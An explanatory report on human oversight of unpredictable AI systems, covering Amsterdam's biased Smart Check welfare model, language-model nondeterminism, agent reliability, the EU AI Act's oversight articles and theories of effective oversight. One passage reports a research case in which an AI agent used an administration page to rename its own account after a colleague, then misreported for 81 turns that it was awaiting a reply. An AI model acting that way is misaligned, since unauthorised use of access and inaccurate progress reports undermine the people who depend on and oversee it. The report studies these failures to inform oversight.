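# Human oversight of AI systems whose outputs are hard to predict

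## What human oversight is, and why AI outputs are hard to predict

Human oversight of an AI system means that assigned people monitor the system while it is in use and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Laws and company policies often rely on it. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest product requirements. The reasoning is that software makes mistakes, and a person with the authority to override it can stop a mistake before it does damage.

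Amsterdam tried an arrangement of this sort in its welfare office in 2023. The city had built a model called Smart Check, which used 15 features to compute a risk score for each benefits application and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and another employee decided on the benefit. The city trained its staff and wrote work instructions warning them not to trust the model too much. Before the trial, the city had found that an early version was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and had retrained the model until most of the bias against applicants with a migration background was gone.

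Then the city ran the corrected model on live applications. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run tests on its own data. It found that the model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and that the bias by nationality had reversed, with Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

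Employees could reject the flag on any file, but they could not see a 22 percent difference between women and men in a single file. The difference appeared only when someone counted the results by group, which is how it was discovered. The city had listed bias among the dangers, but the direction of this bias was a surprise. The case still raises the practical question of whether the power to override or stop a system gives people control over errors that nobody foresaw.

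### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, base their definition of oversight on two acts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means continually observing a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or professional norms. Intervening means responding to a risk found through monitoring by correcting an output, halting the process, referring the case to someone senior, or having the system retrained or redesigned. They add that oversight has to be deliberate, with an organisation assigning someone the job and preparing them for it.

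Intervening depends on monitoring. An overseer with a perfect stop button won't press it without some sign that something is wrong. Unpredictability matters because it makes it harder for the overseer to know when to press the button, even when the button itself works.

Definitions differ on how quickly the overseer must act. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, focuses on real-time oversight in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), because a person can then still act before an output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues also include slower layers of oversight, in which people review results in bulk to prevent future harm, as in the count by group in Amsterdam.

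### In the loop and on the loop

The terms human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop describe a person's role in overseeing a system, but people use both loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until the person has acted, so the person works as a gate. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, and the person watches and can prevent, change or override the result, a role Baum and Laux compare to a switch.

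A person is in the loop if a computer carries out its suggestion only after the person approves it. The person is on the loop if the computer gives them a limited time to object and then goes ahead unless they do. When the person doesn't respond, the computer does nothing under the first design but acts under the second, so the choice of design determines whether an error that nobody notices takes effect. A well-known scale of automation levels places the two designs next to each other, which makes the second look like only a small increase in the machine's authority.

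Smart Check had people both in the loop and on the loop. A flagged application went to a full investigation only after an employee had confirmed the flag, so that employee was in the loop. An application without a flag went on to ordinary processing, where the employee handling it could still refer it to the investigators. If they did nothing, the model's label stood, so they were on the loop for the screening decision. A person's position can therefore differ from one decision to another within the same system. Baum and Laux make this point with a car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could object.

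A person who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop even if they never read any of the cases, so requiring approval is not by itself a safeguard. For this reason, Baum and Laux class oversight as an on-the-loop role, held by someone who stands outside the process and is ready and able to correct it. One person can hold both roles, and often no one else is available, but that person must then check a process they are part of.

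Baum and Laux also use "on-the-loop" for a person who reviews logs every week and for a person who sets limits before the system runs. The weekly reviewer comes too late for the cases already decided. Limits set in advance may suit systems that act too fast for anyone to follow, but a list of forbidden actions covers only the actions its author thought of.

In either position, people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. It takes two forms: a writer using a spell-checker may change a correct word because the program underlined it, or overlook a misspelling because the program did not. The second form is more worrying for unforeseen errors, since the system gives no warning of them. The EDPS attributes automation bias to trust in the system's apparent expertise, especially where the data are so specialised that the operator feels unqualified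 to object. When police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that scored the risk of reoffending, officers kept the final decision on suspects but frequently followed the score. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

### Why the outputs are hard to predict

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If the rule is "flag every application with savings above 10,000 euros", anyone who reads it can say what will happen to the next file. Machine learning instead adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of past examples, so there is no written rule to read. Smart Check was trained on past investigations, and may therefore have picked up the prejudices of the caseworkers who carried them out.

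The city had chosen a model that shows how each feature contributes to a score, but it still could not set the model's behaviour directly. To remove the bias by nationality, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. Among the remaining applications, it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups nearly closed. However, full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that this difference grew after the retraining, although nobody had tried to change the results for parents.

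A model in use can also receive inputs that differ from its training data. More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7 percent of the real population. Lighthouse Reports sees the excess of wrong flags in the pilot as a sign that the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. According to the EDPS, people often wrongly assume that automated systems will operate only in the conditions their designers planned for, and that they will hand unusual cases to a person. A system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway because nobody built a way for it to hand over the case.

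Once trained, Smart Check always computes the same score from the same file, but a language model's output also depends on chance. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this draw. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

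In practice, a language model set to temperature zero often gives different outputs for the same request. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

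The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. A server handles many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch can change the order of the additions, and it depends on how busy the server is, which users don't know. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that token. He then kept the order of the additions constant, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This slowed the computation from 26 seconds to 42 in a separate test on a smaller model.

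How much this variation between runs matters depends on whether one compares wording or correctness. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24 percent of repeated runs at temperature zero for gpt-4o-mini and about 9 percent for llama3.1-8b. When the researchers altered the inputs, the figures rose to 57 and 27 percent. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) counts only how often the outcome on a mathematics question changes when the same model runs again with identical settings. In a test with 6,596 phrasings, between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of outcomes changed, about as many for the better as for the worse, with no systematic shift in accuracy.

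*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, argues for using temperature zero because it greatly reduces the variation and leaves it only on the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. That seems a fair reading of the mathematics result too, though the models in that test were small. But an overseer who sees only the finished text cannot tell which items still vary.

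Removing all the randomness would not make the outputs predictable. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but someone still has to run it on a new input to find out what it does.

Small errors can compound in agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands or using websites. If each step independently succeeds with probability 0.99 and a single failed step ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and a 100-step task with probability of about 0.37. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and their errors are not independent, so this calculation illustrates only the general tendency for longer tasks to fail more often.

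In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks, at temperature zero where possible. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instruction. Over two years, capability had improved rapidly but reliability only slightly, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Randomness may not be the only cause of this inconsistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also examines ambiguous instructions and plans that change from run to run.

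*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how the steps connect. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

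Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of such systems. In the median run, the error occurred 18 percent of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so these figures call for some caution, and a sample of only failed runs cannot show how often agents fail. The findings still suggest that a person who waits for a visible symptom will often intervene late.

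### What an error rate leaves unknown

People who call an AI system unpredictable may mean that they cannot tell what it will output next, that they do not know how often it is wrong, or that they do not know in what ways it can be wrong. People can easily confuse these meanings, usually by treating a measured error rate as if it addressed all three.

A consistency measure used by Rabanser and colleagues shows how little an agent's success rate helps predict whether its next output will be correct. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p, and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that solves six of ten tasks on every run and never solves the other four has an accuracy of 60 percent and a consistency of 1. An agent that solves each of the ten tasks on three runs out of five has the same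 accuracy but a consistency of 0.04. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks not to give it, but users of the second have to check everything because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

The kinds of error are even harder to determine. Suppose a benefits office tests a screening model on 1,000 randomly chosen applications for which it has the correct answers, and finds 50 wrong outputs. The error rate is 5 percent, give or take about 1.4 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. If the next 10,000 applications resemble the test cases, the office can expect roughly 500 errors and plan its staffing around them. That is a big assumption. Amsterdam tested its early model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 the errors were distributed differently. For any single application, the office knows only that the chance of an error is 1 in 20, so the caseworker can't tell from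 the error rate whether to trust or override that output.

Staff then sort the 50 errors and find that 30 come from misread income, 15 from old addresses and 5 from applicants who share a name. They add these findings to the caseworkers' instructions. Suppose the model also makes an error that affects one application in 2,000, say when an applicant's previous municipality has merged with another. The chance that a test of 1,000 applications contains no such case is (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so the test will probably miss it. The error adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, which is far too little to notice, but it will occur about five times in the next 10,000 applications.

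A larger test would help, but rare errors could still go undetected. If a test of n cases finds no errors of a given kind, we can be 95 percent confident only that such errors occur in no more than about 3/n of cases. For 1,000 cases, that is 3 in 1,000, so an error that never appeared in the test could still affect up to about 30 of the next 10,000 applicants. The caseworker handling one of these applications would check the income, address and name and find all three in order, and the instructions would give them no reason to look further.

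## What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act divides the duty of overseeing an AI system in a welfare office between the system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A city that builds a model for its own welfare office, as Amsterdam did, is both. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to do it.

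The main article of the AI Act on human oversight is *Article 14*. Also relevant are *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 13* on information for deployers, *Article 15* on accuracy and robustness, and *Article 26* on the deployer's duties. The European Commission publishes each article on its AI Act Service Desk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and simplified some procedures, but left the core requirements unchanged.

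### Designing a system that people can oversee

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee the systems while they are in use. It does not define "effectively". The duty concerns design, so a provider can comply even if a particular deployer oversees the system badly.

Going by the Act's wording alone, someone who counts a system's results every week oversees it during the period of use, even if they don't monitor it in real time. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for having no rules on how long oversight should last.

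Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Overseers therefore deal largely with risks that design and testing have not removed. This makes their job harder, because a provider can often design out the errors it has identified, and the errors that remain tend to include ones nobody identified.

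The paragraph covers use for the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Foreseeability limits only the kinds of use covered, so oversight should still address the risk when staff use a system as intended and it makes an error nobody expected.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A tool that suggests exam marks to a teacher needs less oversight than an agent that rejects job applications by itself. If the provider later lets the marking tool issue grades directly, it must also strengthen the measures.

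The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider of a benefits model might build in a control that pauses all flagging and a screen that shows how much each feature contributed to the score. It might also instruct the deployer to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications.

The words "when technically feasible" qualify only the built-in measures. A provider that cannot build a useful explanation into its model may omit it, but must still identify measures that the deployer can carry out. Paragraph 1 requires, without exception, that people can oversee the system effectively. Read literally, it bars a provider from marketing a system for which neither kind of measure would work. It is unclear whether authorities will be that strict.

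Corrêa and colleagues see a weakness in this arrangement because the provider chooses the measures without knowing the deployer's circumstances, and the Act does not oblige the two to cooperate. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and can learn from deployers how well the measures work, but by then the system is in use. Corrêa and colleagues therefore want the two sides to discuss oversight before the system is first used. That would help, though Amsterdam had the provider's and the deployer's knowledge in one organisation and still did not foresee the reversed bias.

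### What overseers must be able to do

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, for example with the available interpretation tools;
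- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A provider can build the powers in (d) and (e) into a system, and an engineer can test whether a stop button works. Points (a) to (c) are harder to guarantee because they concern what a person knows and notices. Point (b), for instance, requires only awareness, and an overseer who knows about automation bias can still be subject to it.

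The interpretation tools in (c) can also lead people to trust a system too much. Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which people took explanations as a general sign that a system was competent, without working through them. Explanations can even increase trust in a malfunctioning system. They think the Act accounts for the benefits of transparency but not for these side effects.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the provider fit the oversight abilities to the system. A stop button matters for an agent making a series of bank transfers, where a safe halt leaves no payment half-made. It matters less for a model that scores one file at a time, where the power to override the score is more useful.

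How far a provider can rely on proportionality is debatable. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without a proportionality qualifier, so the better reading seems to be that proportionality can change which abilities overseers need but cannot excuse ineffective oversight. A provider might still claim that explaining a very large model to overseers would cost more than the risk justifies.

### What "unexpected performance" means

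The words "unexpected performance" in point (a) mean that overseers are expected to deal with unexpected errors as well as the failures described in their instructions. The Act does not define the phrase, which can be read in at least two ways.

The narrow reading starts from the Act's definition of performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy that deployers can expect. On this reading, performance would be unexpected when it departs from the stated level, for example when a model with a declared error rate of 5 percent starts getting 8 percent of cases wrong. A benefits office can detect such a change by checking a sample of cases, but it would still miss the rare error affecting applicants whose former municipality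 had merged with another.

On the broad reading, the phrase also covers a new kind of error, however rare. This reading fits the surrounding words better, because an anomaly can occur without changing an average. It also fits the aim of protecting fundamental rights, which belong to each applicant individually. But it makes oversight much more demanding, because overseers would have to recognise an error that nobody had described to them.

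Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to monitor the system for unexpected performance. Even on the broad reading, it does not require overseers to succeed in detecting it, and the Act sets no minimum detection rate.

### Two people for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human in the loop.

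How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker misses one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 25. But the system proposes a match because two faces look alike, and a likeness that fools one checker will often fool the other. If they always miss the same false matches, the rate stays at one in five. Separate verification prevents one checker from copying the other, but it doesn't prevent both from being misled by the same likeness.

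The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers double verification disproportionate. Mistakes in these areas may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 26 still applies a weaker safeguard when police use such a system on recorded material rather than in real time. They may not rely solely on its output to take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person.

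### What the provider must find out and pass on

Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to come after the provider has reduced the risks it can. Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life, beginning with identifying the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". The provider must eliminate or reduce these through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

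That first list leaves out errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The provider can pick them up later, because it must also evaluate "other risks possibly arising" using data it collects once the system is on the market. The measures that Article 9 requires address the risks on the first list, so the provider has to add a new risk there before it leads to new measures. This should happen, since the Act describes the process as continuous and iterative. Until it does, the overseer may be the only protection for the people affected.

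The judgement about residual risk also depends on how well oversight works. Suppose a benefits model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. If overseers catch 450 of them, 50 remain, but if they catch only 150, 350 remain. A provider that counts on overseers to make the risk acceptable needs to estimate what share of errors they will catch. Article 9 does not explain how to do this, and the provider has no past cases of unexpected errors to base an estimate on.

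Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before marketing it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Testing against a threshold for the overall error rate would not reveal a rare kind of error.

Article 13 determines what information the overseer receives. The instructions for use must describe the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the oversight measures, and "any known or foreseeable circumstance" in which its use may lead to risks. The overseer therefore has to detect unexpected performance using instructions that are only required to cover risks the provider knows about or can foresee.

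The document can still help, because the overseer can compare the system's results with it. When appropriate, it must include the system's performance for particular groups of people. If Amsterdam's staff had had figures on wrong flags for women and men, they could have compared them with the pilot's results.

Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their life. A language model that words its answer differently each time could comply if its accuracy holds steady. The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. These could limit the damage from an error even when no overseer notices it.

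For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This kind of feedback loop could arise in a benefits office if staff used the model's flags to decide whom to investigate, and the model then learned from those investigations. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's robustness rules, so providers cannot assume that the text makes clear what they must do.

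### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time, although Corrêa and colleagues list lack of time among the reasons why human supervision becomes meaningless. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to examine a case. Otherwise a deployer could comply by appointing a qualified caseworker with authority to reject any flag, even if she had only a minute for each file.

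Deployers must follow the provider's instructions but may organise their own staff and resources. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this freedom obliges deployers to define and test the overseers' tasks before assigning them. They worry that the Act otherwise puts too much of the burden on individual overseers, whom they call the last and weakest link in the chain.

The deployer must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period, normally at least six months. If the logs record enough about each case, staff can use them for the kind of count by group that exposed the bias in Amsterdam.

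If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system, not just override individual outputs. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Any serious incident must be reported immediately. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory flagging could qualify. Suspension protects people from errors that staff would have missed when checking outputs one by one, but the duty to suspend begins only when someone has found a reason for concern.

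### How the GDPR differs

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

Under the GDPR, an organisation cannot establish human involvement just by having an employee sign every decision. EU data protection authorities, in guidance that Corrêa and colleagues discuss, rejected this as a "token gesture" unless the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision.

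The EU Court of Justice closed another way around Article 22 in its SCHUFA ruling (Case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. If only the bank's final decision counted, involving an employee there might keep the whole process outside Article 22. Baum and Laux note that the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the bank draws strongly on the score. Corrêa and colleagues conclude from the ruling that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome.

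Baum and Laux write that many read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, but they think Article 14 of the AI Act requires a human on the loop. An organisation can meet one requirement and fail the other. If a loan officer examines every application and often departs from the model's score, her decisions may well not be solely automated. But if she cannot tell that the model treats one group worse than another, her oversight may be ineffective under Article 14.

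A lender might instead let a model decide alone while a well-equipped team monitors the results and can halt the model at any time. That could be effective oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, but each decision would still be solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR would apply. Since the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, a deployer that uses personal data may have to satisfy both rules.

In an earlier ruling on airline passenger data (Case C-817/19), the court required member states to give officials "clear and precise rules" for reviewing automated matches. Such rules make individual reviews more consistent, but member states can write them only for problems they anticipate.

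### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

As of October 2026, the oversight duties do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and access to essential public services. A model like Smart Check would probably fall under Annex III. The rules apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Before the Omnibus, these dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

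Oversight duties for AI systems in products may become narrower. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where other product laws already give equivalent protection, and that it may then limit Articles 9 to 15 for those systems. This power does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26. Article 14 does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which include aircraft and cars.

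Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, providers of systems for the uses in Annex III cannot avoid the high-risk class by requiring a person to approve every output. Data Protection Report (2026) quotes the draft as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The class depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review of the outputs does not change.

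The draft does give human involvement a minor role in classification. Under Article 6(3), a system for an Annex III use can fall outside the high-risk class if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. How people work with the system may help the provider show this. But the Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, and they do not apply to systems that profile people. Smart Check scored individual applicants on their characteristics, so it would very likely have been high-risk regardless of how many employees reviewed its flags.

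According to a summary on Mondaq, the draft treats AI systems that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, including agents that coordinate their actions, so splitting a task among several systems does not avoid the rules either. Deployers who build such systems should also check whether they count as providers. Data Protection Report warns that a company that creates an agent to sift CVs can become a provider. It would then have to design the agent for oversight as well as assign the overseers.

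The guidelines appear to exist only as a draft as of early October 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6* (2026) report that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects authorities to use it as a benchmark.

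The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. In them, the Commission promises separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements for those systems, and notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

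## Theoretical arguments about intervening against unexpected errors

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers must be able to detect and address unexpected performance. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have used theoretical arguments to examine what a person needs in order to stop an error that nobody has described to them. These arguments can show what oversight requires and where it is likely to fail, but not how often real overseers succeed.

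### What an overseer needs besides a stop button

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including that there is a risk and which action would reduce it;
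- self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

A stop button gives an overseer causal power, but Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight also requires epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose an overseer watches a fleet of self-driving cars through a long, uneventful night and can halt any car at once. If the job is so dull that nobody could stay focused on it, she lacks self-control in their sense. If she is alert but her screen doesn't show the danger, she lacks epistemic access. If her bonus depends on keeping the cars moving, she may lack fitting intentions and hesitate even when she sees the danger.

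A stop button or override does not always give the human overseer causal power over the system. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a broken stop button or an override that the organisation ignores by default. An override that is available for only a split second may be just as ineffective.

Unexpected errors mainly threaten the overseer's epistemic access. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, so she can stop a robot arm swinging towards a colleague without knowing why it moved. A wrongly refused benefit gives no such visible sign. To recognise it, she needs facts about the applicant, which are in the model's input, not its score. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions interpreting the output but not understanding the input. An overseer who sees only a risk score cannot notice that the applicant's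 former municipality has merged with another.

Some measures help meet one condition but make another harder to meet. Making overseers accountable may keep them attentive, but if they must file a report after every override, they may let an output stand when they cannot explain what is wrong with it. This is a particular problem with unexpected errors, because the overseer may at first have only a suspicion.

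Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions make a person morally responsible. It follows that an overseer who could not have known about an error is not morally responsible for missing it, even if she had full authority to override. They caution that legal responsibility may work differently.

They deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" because it varies with context, so the four conditions are more useful for explaining why an arrangement fails than for establishing that one works.

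### Where the person enters the computation

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) analyse how a system divides work between person and machine, using the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source called the oracle a question, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The person can also respond with an emergency stop, which ends the run without an output and does not count as a different output.

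Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three setups by the number of real queries:

- In trivial monitoring there are none. The person can stop the program but cannot change what it computes. In mathematical terms, the program computes a total function on its own, with a fixed output for every input.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, and the person's answer is the final output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program turns one problem into a single question about another and adopts the answer.
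- In involved interaction there is more than one, with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can use each answer to choose its next question.

They illustrate the setups with a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, it suggests one route, which the driver can take or ignore. Under endpoint action, it offers several routes and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver says she wants to visit her sibling, the planner asks when she must arrive and what she is bringing, and it may then suggest the train.

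Chiodo and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" more broadly than Baum and Laux do. Baum and Laux would say that a clerk who can only approve or block each payment is in the loop, because nothing happens until she acts. Chiodo and colleagues would classify her role as trivial monitoring, because she cannot change the payment.

Trivial monitoring is especially prone to human failure. The person has little to do, so she may tire, trust the machine too much, or lack the courage to halt it. Endpoint action concentrates the risk in one decision, which an incomplete or late message can ruin. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where the alarm system was not AI but had the same structure. The system sent the message "fire" without an exact location. An employee on his third day on the job sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More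 than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

Involved interaction gives the person more chances to catch an error, but it is also the most complex setup. People tire during long exchanges, and their biases can accumulate across decisions. Many small exchanges can also look like human influence while hardly changing the result.

Chiodo and colleagues still prefer involved interaction, because the person can contribute her judgement and see more of the intermediate steps. For unexpected errors, this advantage depends on who starts the exchange. Their formal model treats a question from the program and an uninvited interruption by the person as the same, although they acknowledge in a footnote that the difference matters for safety. It matters a lot here, because a program is unlikely to ask about a problem its designers never thought of. A credit-scoring program that asks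 whether an applicant's postcode is relevant might never ask whether it is out of date.

The word "trivial" can also mislead, since it describes only the person's effect on the computation. A nurse who stops a drug pump before it delivers a fatal dose saves the patient without computing anything.

Chiodo and colleagues claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and clear responsibility. In involved interaction, the person can follow and steer more of the process. But each answer changes the program's next question, and each question changes how the person sees the case, so it is hard to tell afterwards whose contribution caused the result. In endpoint action, it is clear who made the final decision, but that person may understand little of what led to it.

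"Unavoidable" seems too strong, because logging reduces the problem. If the program is deterministic and a log records every question and answer, an investigator can rerun it with one answer changed. Logging does not remove the problem, though, because the person might then have answered the later questions differently, and the investigator cannot test this.

Clearly assigned responsibility can also be unfair. The person who made the last decision is easy to identify even when the fault lay in the information she received. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making her a scapegoat and suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. When nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, the court held each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure at that employer.

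### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

Knowing enough to intervene usually takes skill, which automation can erode. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. It describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and they must take over when something goes wrong. They therefore face the rare, hard cases without the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

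An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. An operator who has long only watched a machine run the process may become inexperienced again. If he then takes over and sees a strange reading, he may not know whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last action.

Knowledge fades as well, because people most easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had gained through years of manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

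Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators can rely on an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people, since it is unclear by what standard a person should judge those decisions.

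Suppose a caseworker reviews 50 benefits files a day and one file in 2,000 contains a certain unexpected error. She will see the error about once every 40 working days. If the provider halves the error rate, fewer applicants suffer, but she will see it only about once every 80 days. This is why Bainbridge thinks the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. But trainers cannot simulate unknown faults, so they can only teach general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge finds it ironic that organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

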